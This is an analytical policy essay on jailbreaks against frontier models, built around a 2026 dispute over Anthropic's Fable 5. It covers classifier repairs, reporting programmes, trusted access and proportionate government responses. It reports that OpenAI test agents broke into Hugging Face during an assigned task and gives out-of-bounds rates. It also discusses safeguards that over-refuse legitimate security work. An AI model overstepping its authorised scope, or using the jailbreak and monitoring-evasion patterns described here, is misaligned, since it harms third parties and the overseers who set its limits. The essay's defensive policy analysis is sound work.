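Anthropic's position implies something like the first row. Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so finding one should hardly change anyone's mind. The evidence for the second row is that a simple request to repair code got through after thousands of hours of testing. Anthropic has not said whether the testers missed it, which would be worrying, or noticed it and thought it harmless, which would be less so.

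The order in which the models returned fits parts of both arguments. Mythos 5 came back first, although it has fewer safeguards, because the government could limit access to organisations it had approved. That makes sense if officials were worried about who could reach the underlying model. But Fable 5, which uses the same model, then returned to the general public, even though the new classifier had not reduced D \ A. So by the end of June, officials must have been satisfied that the safeguards would hold well enough, or that Anthropic's promises of closer cooperation made up for the remaining risk.

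### What the unpublished evidence could change

The government ran its own tests, according to a US official who spoke to Axios, but has not published the results. Anthropic's account of the capability gain would be wrong, or at least badly incomplete, if the testers used the technique to find difficult flaws that other models miss. If they only repeated Amazon's demonstration, the NSA's "proof" would show that the bypass worked, which Anthropic doesn't dispute, but would reveal little about how much the bypass helped an attacker.

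Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Commerce Department's directive relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence uses by countries such as Russia and China, but did not explain which of those uses the models made possible. Members of Congress who questioned the decision were no better informed. Their letter of June 18 relies on public accounts and conversations with experts (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

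Amazon's report would settle some smaller questions, such as how many requests the researchers made, how many failed, and how much of the work they did by hand. It could also show whether Anthropic's exploit demonstration and Moussouris's patch tests were the same code.

There may also have been more than one jailbreak. CyberScoop mentions a second researcher who claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards, and nobody has said publicly what the five other companies told officials. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. If officials had several that worked on different tasks, they had better grounds for doubting the safeguards as a whole than the Amazon report alone provided.

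## Repairing safeguards and reporting flaws

Anthropic brought Fable 5 back by training a classifier to block one jailbreak technique. Developers usually respond to a jailbreak this way, leaving the model unchanged and trying to remove tasks from J, the set that the technique unlocks. Such repairs can be quick, but they may not stop prompts that differ much from the reported one, and they usually block some legitimate work.

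### From report to fix

A repair starts when someone reports a jailbreak to the developer or the developer finds one through its own monitoring. In June, Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

Staff then try to reproduce the jailbreak. They have to run it repeatedly, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and they have to test it on more tasks than the report mentions. Next they rate it. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic said its response would depend on how widely known a jailbreak was, how many tasks it unlocked, how good the answers were, and how much a fix would burden the company and its legitimate users. Anthropic now proposes rating cybersecurity jailbreaks with CJS, and has promised to start temporary countermeasures against the most severe ones as soon as it confirms the rating.

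A classifier retrained on a single jailbreak prompt may learn only that prompt's wording, so the developer asks a language model to write many more prompts that use the same trick to request other harmful things. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) calls this "jailbreak proliferation". The developer then trains the classifier on these prompts together with harmless ones, so that it doesn't learn to block everything that looks similar.

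Before deploying the new classifier, the developer needs to know how many harmless requests it would block. A shadow deployment can help measure this by running the classifier on real traffic and recording what it would have blocked, without blocking anything. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, in which an Anthropic system would have refused 0.05% of requests.

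After deployment, testers attack the system again. Anthropic has promised to share its fixes for significant jailbreaks with the US government so officials can test them independently.

In 2025, Anthropic took 30–40 minutes to train a new classifier and another hour or two to evaluate it, but putting it into production could take days. Anthropic expected ordinary repairs to take 1–10 days in total, and repairs for attacks that exposed a fundamental weakness to take weeks or months. The June repair took 18 days from the government's order to the lifting of the controls. A US official said it took that long partly because government testers rejected the first changes.

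Fast repairs matter because Anthropic doesn't expect to prevent every jailbreak. In a 2025 report, it predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak for biological and similar weapons would be available on at most 10% to 20% of days. Ten percent of a year is about 36 days. If each repair took ten days, four public jailbreaks a year would exceed that total, but if each took two days, 18 would stay within it.

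### How far a fix reaches

Peng and colleagues tested quick repairs against six known kinds of attack on three models, each protected by a filter that checked users' requests. Retraining the filter worked best. With one example of each kind of attack, it cut the success rate of the same attacks by 99.6% and of altered versions by 93.6%.

Those percentages imply very different success rates for attackers, even though they look similar. If every attempt had worked before the repair, an attacker who repeated the old method would now succeed about once in 250 attempts, and one who altered it would succeed about once in 16. Another method in the study, which blocked particular patterns of text, also did well against the original attacks but lost much more of its effect against altered ones. Peng and colleagues found that generating more examples helped a great deal, while using a more capable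 model to write them helped only modestly.

Anthropic tested the same approach on about 16,000 prompts from people who had attacked an early version of its classifiers. It sorted the prompts by date, generated variations on the earlier half and retrained the classifier on them. The success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. But people wrote those later prompts to attack the old classifier, and real attackers would adapt to the new one, so the drop probably overstates what a repair achieves in practice.

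The 99% figure for Fable 5's June repair has a similar limit, because it covers only the technique in the Amazon report. A classifier can learn to treat a request to repair code like a request to review it for security problems. But even with a retrained classifier, a model can't repair a flaw without revealing it.

FAR.AI's tests show that jailbreak techniques can keep working when developers block only the exact prompts. Timm and colleagues expected developers to have blocked widely shared jailbreaks word for word, so they usually put the underlying trick in a new form. That was enough to produce hundreds of universal jailbreaks for the two weaker models. They recommend that developers also monitor the model's reasoning, internal activity and answers, which an attacker can't disguise as easily as a request. These checks would have helped less in June, when the model's answer was a legitimate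 repair.

### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

To meet FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, published in July 2026, developers must deal with whole classes of attack. Their model's safeguards must stop every known or easily discovered version of certain common jailbreaks from *reliably* producing usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. These jailbreaks are the 67 building blocks from FAR.AI's tests and their combinations.

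FAR.AI limited the standard to attacks that other developers already defend against in their products, so a company that fails can't argue that the problem is unsolved. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models to test more closely. A common test would be useful, since *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work.

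Passing the standard is much weaker evidence than failing it. The standard leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, and FAR.AI's tests count only universal jailbreaks, so a model could be open to many harmful narrow jailbreaks and still pass. Fable 5 would presumably have passed even without the June repair. The standard also depends on what the best developers already do, because FAR.AI can't expect a defence of everyone until someone is using it.

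### The cost in legitimate work

In Anthropic's 2025 test, the retrained classifier blocked 21.5% of a set of advanced but harmless biology questions, up from 17.9%. If ten repairs each added 3.6 points, the classifier would block more than half of these questions. Anthropic thought it could avoid much of this increase by adding harmless advanced biology to the training data, and its August 2026 update to Fable 5 shows that a developer can reverse this kind of overblocking. Peng and colleagues found that their best method barely increased refusals, but they measured this on ordinary chatbot conversations, which seldom resemble an attack the way a security engineer's requests often do.

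Anthropic has not published how many more harmless coding and debugging requests Fable 5's June repair blocked. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris points out that defenders do this routine work every day, and that each block leaves them with the weaker Opus 4.8 while attackers keep using other models. She adds that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, and that the threat of export controls now pushes every US developer towards oversensitive safeguards. She compares this with the 1990s, when the US treated strong encryption as a munition and web software shipped with encryption that attackers could easily break.

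Anthropic's retesting gives her argument some support. Opus 4.8 found the same flaws that Fable 5 did in the Amazon report, so sending such requests to Opus 4.8 withholds almost nothing from an attacker. A defender looking for simple flaws also loses little. The defender loses more on difficult work, where Fable 5 is better than Opus 4.8, but rerouting that work may also deny an attacker something useful.

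*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives figures for the safeguards as they stood at the June launch, before the repair. It reports that Fable 5 scored 93.2% on graduate-level science questions, but only 55.6% if refusals counted as wrong answers. On a test of longer tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% for those its safeguards sent to Opus 4.8, or 22.0% overall. If the overall figure is a simple average across tasks, the safeguards diverted about 15% of them. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the gap of about five points doesn't show how much the diversion lowered the pass rate.

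Blocking therefore caused serious problems in some fields and minor ones in others. To judge the June repair, outsiders would need the rate of blocked coding requests just before and just after it. Anthropic later cut the cybersecurity blocks sharply with Fable 5.1, so at least some of the problems were temporary.

### When a bypass succeeds

Monitoring can catch misuse that the developer's classifiers missed. It can be slower and more expensive than a classifier that has to act before the user gets an answer, and it can compare many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. The attack is obvious when the requests are viewed together, even though each one may look unremarkable.

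This is why Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models for 30 days. The rule mainly affected businesses that had arranged for Anthropic to store nothing, because Anthropic already kept data from consumer accounts. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes a retreat after business customers objected, but the retreat is partial. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30 days remains the default, and eligible companies can avoid it only until Anthropic finishes a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

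Suppose that monitoring has a 5% chance of flagging any one harmful exchange, independently of the others.

| Harmful exchanges | Chance that monitoring flags at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |

Someone who relies on narrow jailbreaks fails often, so they soon reach the lower rows. The developer can then ban the account, which at least slows the attacker down, and use the logs to repair the classifier.

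A universal jailbreak that someone uses once is much harder to deal with. The attacker may have developed it on a different account or bought it, and needs only one conversation. Monitoring will probably miss that conversation, and even if it doesn't, the attacker already has the answer, so banning the account achieves almost nothing.

A late warning is more useful when the attacker needs more time to act. An intruder can use a working exploit within hours, but building a biological weapon takes weeks or months, so the AI developer may still have time to alert the authorities if it can identify the user. Anthropic assumed in its 2025 report that amateurs would need sustained help, but acknowledged that an amateur might get a good plan in one short session and carry it out without the model.

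### Why researchers struggle to report jailbreaks

Outsiders find many jailbreaks, and developers can't repair the ones they don't know about. In August 2026, Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety nonprofit MATS, argued that these outsiders have no safe and reliable way to report what they find.

Many developers have no suitable channel for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, where they have such programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google told users to report problems through its products, but the forms there don't let a researcher describe a technique. Google says fixing jailbreaks takes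 long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because developers can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The evidence on altered attacks suggests both sides are partly right.

Researchers also face legal risks. Trying to get harmful answers breaks most developers' usage rules, and developers' promises not to sue may not cover jailbreaks. For example, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who report ordinary security flaws in good faith, but the policy excludes jailbreaks and gives an email address for reporting them. Developers may have a legal reason to ignore reports, since a record that they knew about a danger could help someone sue them later.

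OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks related to weapons, but only from people who join a programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic runs two very different programmes on HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with security researchers:

| | Biology | Cybersecurity (Fable 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Payment | Up to $35,000 | None |
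| NDA | Required | Not required |
| Publishing a jailbreak | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Allowed after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| Telling other affected developers | No clear permission | Explicitly allowed |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than to the severity of the risk. Anthropic set up the cybersecurity programme just after the government forced Fable 5 offline. That pressure may well explain the timing, but Anthropic also has a better reason for secrecy in biology, where a leaked answer could do far more damage.

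Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays only for universal jailbreaks, and pays more when the model's answers are more detailed and accurate. Participants get free access to a test version of the company's latest model and a set of harmful questions to make it answer. If a success takes 50 hours, as Anthropic estimated in 2025, the top payment works out to $700 an hour. A researcher who succeeds once in ten tries would average only $70 an hour. Anthropic pays contractors to watch for black markets in jailbreaks, and has said it may raise its payments if criminals offer more.

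Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for reporting universal biology jailbreaks and doesn't tell users to join the bounty programme first, so the claim that outsiders have nowhere to report flaws is slightly too strong in its case. But the page doesn't mention payment or when the finder may publish. Established organisations do better. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that FAR.AI found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and worked with both developers to reduce the risk.

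Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to accept reports all year on every serious type of misuse, publish how they grade those reports, and offer an independent appeal. NDAs could still cover harmful answers and full prompts. But researchers should be free to warn governments and other affected developers, and to describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes.

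Under the proposal, an independent clearinghouse would later take over much of this work. It would receive reports, grade them and warn every affected developer at once. Developers would have a limited time to fix the problem, after which the clearinghouse would help the finder publish. It would also report how long each company took. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software since 1988. FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026, already sends the center reports about AI systems.

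When a jailbreak works on eight companies' models, the finder may tell only one of them. A clearinghouse would solve this problem, but it would also hold a collection of the most dangerous jailbreaks, which criminals and spies would want to steal. It would need to store as few complete prompts as possible.

### What to publish and what to keep secret

When Anthropic finds a flaw in other people's software, it aims to publish the details after 30 days if the flaw is serious, or 45 days if it is less serious, unless there is a strong security reason to wait. Its biology programme has no such deadline for jailbreaks of Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* also argues that developers should tell each other about significant risks and how to reduce them. That is hard to reconcile with an NDA that doesn't clearly let a finder share this information with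 other developers.

Practices for repairing and reporting software flaws apply only partly to jailbreaks. A developer can repair a hosted model for every user at once, whereas software owners have to install an update, so a jailbreak can be published sooner after the repair. But attackers can rewrite a published jailbreak, and it may work on other models. Nobody can repair the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

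The right amount of secrecy therefore depends on what the technique unlocks and how easily others can adapt it:

| Type of jailbreak | Publish | Keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | The technique and examples, after a short wait for the developer to object | Usually nothing |
| Narrow harmful, cybersecurity | The technique, after a fix or a deadline | Working attack code |
| Universal, cybersecurity | Its existence and severity early, and a general description after affected developers have had time to fix it | Full prompts, while variants still work |
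| Any harmful jailbreak in biology | Its existence, severity and time to repair | Prompts and answers, perhaps permanently |

Publishing minor jailbreaks lets outsiders check whether they really are minor. If Amazon's report had been public in June, other experts could have tested Anthropic's account within days. But even these reports should go to the developer first, because the finder may be wrong about what else a technique can do.

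Publishing the prompt for a universal biology jailbreak would do the public little good, and one reader with the right skills could use it to do enormous harm. People can still learn that the jailbreak exists, and how long it went unrepaired, without learning how to use it. Other developers and governments need more detail, because the same jailbreak may work on models they are responsible for. An NDA that prevents the finder from warning them protects the first developer's reputation but leaves everyone else less safe.

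Developers also have to decide how much to reveal about their safeguards. Anthropic at first did not tell users when Fable 5's safeguards on AI development research had affected a request. In a statement that Willison quotes, it explained that visible safeguards need to be more robust because attackers can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. It then reversed the decision and called it the wrong tradeoff. As Moussouris notes, a visible refusal gives an attacker a clue about where the boundary lies. But without one, a legitimate user can't tell a blocked request from a poor answer and has no reason to report a false alarm.

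## Restricting the capability itself

If the worry is D \ A, the most that any jailbreak could release, a developer or government can limit who uses the model, attach conditions to its release, or withdraw it. Like repairing a classifier, these measures leave the model just as capable, but they also reduce the number of people who can try to misuse it.

### Trusted access

Trusted access means giving vetted users a model with fewer safeguards than the public gets. Anthropic began doing this on April 7, 2026, as its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes. About 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, could use Claude Mythos Preview to test their own defences. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that Anthropic added 150 more on June 2, including companies that supply power, water, healthcare and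 communications. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access.

Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that offering such a model to everyone would take safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later, on June 9, it released Fable 5, the same day it gave Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. An official who read both announcements could reasonably have wondered what had changed. The change was probably less sudden than it looks, because Anthropic says it had doubled the number of staff working on the safeguards in the month before launch.

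In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its verification programme for security professionals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists three levels of access, all of which include its most capable models. An article by 정 (2026) on the Korean news site iNews24, *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지*, describes who qualifies for each level. Anthropic now vets new applicants for the top level together with the US government, which objected in the spring to some of the organisations Anthropic had added by itself.

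OpenAI took a more open approach from the start. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April OpenAI shifted from restricting what models do to verifying who uses them, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), published by OpenAI, describes the two levels of its current programme, Daybreak.

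| Level | Who can use it | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public models | Anyone | Help with secure coding; most other cybersecurity work blocked |
| Anthropic, defensive access | Public bodies, companies and universities | Help with running security centres and analysing vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, red-team access | Vetted security teams | Penetration and attack testing, except work that could cause damage on a large scale |
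| Anthropic, specialised access | Existing Glasswing members and a few others | Testing the protections of power grids, aviation, telecoms, bank transfers and government networks |
| OpenAI, public models | Anyone | Defensive help, with some of Astra's hacking abilities held back |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | General models with looser safeguards for defensive work |
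| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved users who do offensive testing | Models trained specially for cybersecurity |

OpenAI's figures show how much difference the level makes. The company measured how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with all its safeguards on. With Daybreak Blue, which removes the outer filters, the rate rose only to 2.0% because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. An attacker who fooled only the filters would therefore have gained little on these tasks.

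GPT-5.6-Cyber refused less often than the ordinary model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but was not always more skilled. It did worse on one of OpenAI's tests of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, apparently because it wrote shorter reports. So OpenAI is largely giving vetted users a capability that its public model already has but refuses to use.

Something similar seems true of GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that OpenAI released on November 5 and rates as Critical. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model for finding and validating exploitable flaws "while staying within the scope that researchers set". Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that the model found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity. But Irregular, an outside security lab, judged it broadly comparable to Astra except on long, multi-step tasks.

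OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Cyber to a few approved customers in Daybreak Red because of the risk of misuse, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026). By default, their requests have to come from approved networks. OpenAI said the rest of Daybreak Red would get the model over the following weeks. It also offered early access to Astra through Daybreak Blue to more organisations and to individual researchers. Google had also started with vetted defenders when it launched Gemini 4 Argon in September.

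### What vetting can miss

An honest customer's AI agent can still attack the wrong target. In July, agents in OpenAI's own test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on an assigned task. OpenAI then built a test that gives an agent a hard assignment with easy but off-limits targets nearby. Riley reports that, without safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber went out of bounds in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%.

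If runs were independent, a team that ran the older model 100 times under these conditions would almost certainly see at least one violation. With the newer model, the chance would be about 7%. OpenAI saw no violations by GPT-6 Cyber after adding the instructions. The test is designed to tempt the model, so ordinary work should cause fewer violations, but a team that runs thousands of agents can't ignore even a small rate.

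Criminals can also steal an account that gives them the model without a jailbreak. If 10,000 people have access and thieves take over one account in 2,000 each year, they would get five accounts a year. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September, which makes theft harder. It also monitors use and makes customers sign legal statements.

Vetting also leaves out people who need the help. When Glasswing had about 50 members, lawmakers and others complained that smaller organisations couldn't learn what the members had found. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent risks. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic changed its disclosure policy amid this pressure.

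A developer can also share a model's results without giving access to the model. In October, Anthropic began offering free scans by its strongest models to open-source projects, whose volunteers might not pass vetting or have time to apply. The maintainers learn about flaws in their own software without anyone gaining a tool for attacking other people's software.

정 reports that vetted users found more than 129,000 flaws through Glasswing between April and July, and that Anthropic rated 33,000 of them as high risk. But finding flaws doesn't fix them, and when Anthropic (2026) launched the scans, it conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

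### Government tests before release

On June 2, ten days before the Fable 5 directive, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It called for a framework to test whether leading models can be used for hacking, and it set up a clearinghouse for government agencies to handle software vulnerabilities. A White House official said in August that the framework was finished on time and that talks on the next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Companies can choose whether to take part in the tests.

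The tests cover offensive capability, which the jailbreak severity scales leave out. Officials could use them to judge how serious a failure of a model's safeguards would be, but not how likely the safeguards are to fail. Anthropic has promised to go further and give officials early access to both the model and its safeguards, with help from its technical staff. The promise covers models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and people could disagree about which models qualify.

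The word "voluntary" has also been slightly misleading since June. A company could decline the tests without breaking any rule, but most would probably rather take them, knowing that the government had already forced one developer's models offline at a few hours' notice.

Anthropic wants binding rules that apply equally to every leading developer. The June dispute shows why a company might want this. Officials took no action against other companies' models because they fell below the bar Mythos had set, but no published rule defined that bar. A hazard scale set in law, with capability levels and the safeguards required at each, would let developers know the requirements in advance.

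The hard part would be keeping the scale up to date. If lawmakers had fixed the bar at the level of Mythos Preview in April, the open-weight GLM-5.3 would have come close to it by August, and before long the law would restrict many ordinary models. If the bar rose with the technology, the law would restrict only the leading company, even though the models just below the bar became more dangerous every year. Lawmakers could reasonably use a fixed bar to decide which models need testing and a moving one to decide whether a restriction would still deny attackers any capability.

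### The reported demand to block every jailbreak

Wired reported that White House officials told Anthropic during the June talks that they would not approve Fable 5's release until it was impossible to jailbreak. Park (2026) summarises the report in *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No*, but wrongly describes Fable as a model that had never been on the market, so the article is not a reliable source for the details.

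Developers can make jailbreaks rarer, but security researchers consider it impossible to show that none exists. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical connections, and a cleverly worded prompt can change that behaviour in ways nobody expected. The model has no list of forbidden topics that a developer could lock away.

To be 95% confident that fewer than one jailbreak attempt in a million succeeds, testers would need to make about three million attempts without a success. If attackers then made ten million attempts, up to about ten might still work. The calculation also assumes that attackers use the same methods as the testers, but in practice they invent new ones.

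Meeting the demand would also be a poor measure of safety. A wider safety margin blocks more requests that are probably harmless, and each added block is something new to bypass. A developer that narrowed its margin would therefore have fewer minor jailbreaks to report, even though its model would be easier to misuse.

Officials either dropped the demand or never meant it literally. They lifted the controls on June 30 even though Anthropic's new classifier still let the Amazon technique through in a small fraction of cases.

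A government could set conditions that a developer can meet and an outsider can check. It might require that skilled testers fail to find a universal jailbreak within a fixed number of hours, that a jailbreak cost an attacker at least a certain amount to develop, or that the developer fix serious jailbreaks within a few days. These limits would be somewhat arbitrary, but a company could meet them, whereas a rule against all jailbreaks would effectively ban releasing models, since AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it examined.

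### Open-weight models

An attacker doesn't need a jailbreak for an open-weight model, because anyone who has the weights can remove its safeguards. In the notation used earlier, J grows to cover all of D, so the release adds

D \ A

for everyone who has the computers to run the model. Breadth, ease and discoverability are then as high as they can be, and a jailbreak severity scale has nothing left to grade. The only useful thing to classify is the capability.

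An open-weight model has to be tested before release because the release can't be reversed, whereas the developer of a hosted model can watch how people use it and change the safeguards. The tests should also cover the model with its refusals trained away, since attackers will use it in that form.

Open-weight models also limit what a government gains by restricting a hosted one. Moussouris predicted in June that such models would soon catch up, and GLM-5.3's results in August support her prediction fairly well. She concluded that the restrictions do nothing to impede attackers.

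That conclusion is too strong, because a delay of a few months is worth something if defenders use it. AISI's estimated lag of 4 to 7 months is about 17 to 30 weeks. If software owners could fix 1,000 of Glasswing's high-risk flaws a week, fixing all 33,000 would take 33 weeks, slightly longer than the longest estimated delay. At 2,000 a week, they would finish with time to spare unless the lag was close to 4 months.

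Trusted access lets defenders use the model to fix flaws while most attackers don't have it. Withdrawing the model also slows attackers down, but it takes the model away from defenders too.

### What happened with intrusion software

Export controls have affected defenders before, in the Wassenaar dispute that Moussouris helped to resolve. The 2013 controls defined "intrusion software" by what it does, as software that avoids detection or defeats a device's protections and then either takes or changes data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside.

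That describes spyware well, but it also describes much of the code that security researchers write to prove that a flaw is real. A researcher who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might have needed an export licence to explain it to that company, and the flaw would have stayed open while the researcher waited. Luta Security says the wording unintentionally threatened "catastrophic delays for defenders".

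The negotiators eventually kept the category but exempted reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks from the controls on sharing technical knowledge. People could then freely send an explanation of an exploit abroad to someone who would fix the flaw. The exemptions repaired the rule by adding the purpose of the exchange, which the original definition had left out.

The repair took about four years. The June directive had a similar fault because it sorted people by nationality, and so covered foreign defenders and even Anthropic's foreign employees. The government partly fixed this within two weeks by letting approved organisations and their foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. It would have been better to include that exemption in the original order, and the Wassenaar dispute had given officials good reason to think of it.

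### The proportionality test

Courts in Germany, in the EU and in many other countries use a proportionality test to decide whether a government may restrict people's rights. It has three questions:

1. Does the measure serve its aim?
2. Would a milder measure serve the aim equally well?
3. Do the gains outweigh the costs?

A measure has to pass all three. US courts don't apply this as a general rule, so it would not have determined whether the June directive was legal, but it is still useful for comparing responses to a jailbreak. The table shows how it applies to withdrawing a whole model.

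| | Minor jailbreak | Narrow harmful jailbreak | Universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does withdrawal prevent harm? | Hardly any | Some | A lot, if the model is well ahead of other tools |
| Would a milder measure do? | Yes: log it, and repair it if that is cheap | Usually: block that task until the repair is ready | Sometimes: limit the affected field to vetted users |
| Do the gains outweigh the costs? | No | Rarely | Often, until a repair is ready |

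Withdrawing a model isn't justified over a minor jailbreak that gets it to explain a well-known flaw, because the jailbreak gives nobody anything dangerous and withdrawal would take the model away from millions of people. If a jailbreak is harmful but narrow, such as one that produces a single kind of malware, the developer can block that kind of request for a few days, even crudely, and leave everything else running. Withdrawal could be justified for a narrow jailbreak if it enables a task with catastrophic results, such as help with a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, and the developer can't block that task reliably.

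The answer for a universal jailbreak depends on the model. The two techniques that worked on eight and seven AI services in 2025 were about as broad as jailbreaks get, but withdrawing those services would have kept little from attackers. For a model with a high ceiling, the numbers can look very different. Suppose, with invented values, that a universal jailbreak does 100 units of harm a day:

| Response | Harm per day | Cost to legitimate users per day | Total |
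|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Repair the classifier | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Withdraw the model | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Withdrawal is worse than the repair, though much better than doing nothing, which is the comparison its supporters tend to make. It passes the second question, strictly applied, because the repair doesn't stop all the harm. It fails the third because it prevents 10 more units of harm than the repair but loses 28 more units of benefit.

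If the repair takes five days, however, the only options during that time are to withdraw the model or do nothing. Withdrawal causes a loss of 150 units but prevents a loss of 500, so the best response is to withdraw the model until the repair is finished.

### Acting before anyone knows the breadth

Officials usually have to decide how to respond before they know whether a jailbreak is narrow or broad. People report the tasks they tried, so a broad technique often looks narrow at first. Finding out how broad it is takes days, while an attacker may need only hours, and nobody can take back an exploit or a weapon design once it is out. The precautionary argument is that a government should therefore restrict the model first and investigate afterwards.

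Whether this makes sense depends on the odds and the stakes. Let *q* be the chance that the safeguards are weak enough for attackers to use a universal jailbreak, *H* the harm per day if they are, and *C* the cost per day of a withdrawal. If the harm is negligible otherwise, withdrawing the model is worthwhile when

qH > C

With the values above, *H* is 100 and *C* is 30, so precaution justifies a withdrawal only if *q* is more than 30%. In the earlier example about the Amazon report, *q* was 12% if strong safeguards would often let a narrow jailbreak through, and 36% if they seldom would. Only the second case would justify a withdrawal. If *H* were 1,000, the cutoff would fall to 3% and both cases would justify one. The precautionary argument therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the underlying model is, which governments can measure before any jailbreak appears.

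The reply is that a temporary limit with a set review date gives the same protection with fewer drawbacks. Suppose *q* is 36%, testers need three days to find out how weak the safeguards are, and a repair takes 18 days.

| | Expected harm prevented | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw for all 18 days | 0.36 × 18 × 100 = 648 | 18 × 30 = 540 |
| Withdraw for 3 days, then continue only if the safeguards are weak | 0.36 × 18 × 100 = 648 | (3 + 0.36 × 15) × 30 = 252 |

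The two policies prevent the same harm, but the reviewable one costs less than half as much. It saves money whenever the tests might show that there is no serious danger.

This assumes that the tests are accurate and that officials act on the results. Three days may be too short to rule out a broad technique, and an official who fears blame for an attack has a strong reason to extend the limit. A deadline helps only if whoever extends it must justify the extension with evidence that the developer can see and dispute.

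The handling of Astra was close to this, because OpenAI held the model back in August without waiting for proof that it had Critical capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber a few days later, so they had a better tool during the delay. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also withheld some cyber abilities from the public version of Astra. However, OpenAI was restricting its own product and could end the delay whenever it liked.

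### Was the June directive proportionate?

The government wanted to keep foreign adversaries from using Mythos-level hacking abilities. The directive served that aim to some extent, but indirectly, by leading Anthropic to take both models offline. If Anthropic had been able to check who its users were, an order based on nationality would have left an American criminal free to use Fable 5. On the public evidence, the reported technique also gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models.

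The directive does worst on the second question, because several milder measures were available. The government could have restricted Fable 5 alone, set a review date a few days away, or asked Anthropic to send all coding requests to Opus 4.8 temporarily. Rerouting those requests would have annoyed programmers, but everyone else could have kept using the model, and it would have covered the repair requests that the cybersecurity classifiers missed. Attackers would find it much harder to hide that a request involves code than that it involves an attack.

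Officials can reply that they first asked for a milder step, a voluntary fix or withdrawal, and that Anthropic refused. But the 90-minute deadline that Anthropic describes left almost no time to negotiate a compromise. If officials also wanted every jailbreak blocked, Anthropic could not have met the condition for ending the controls.

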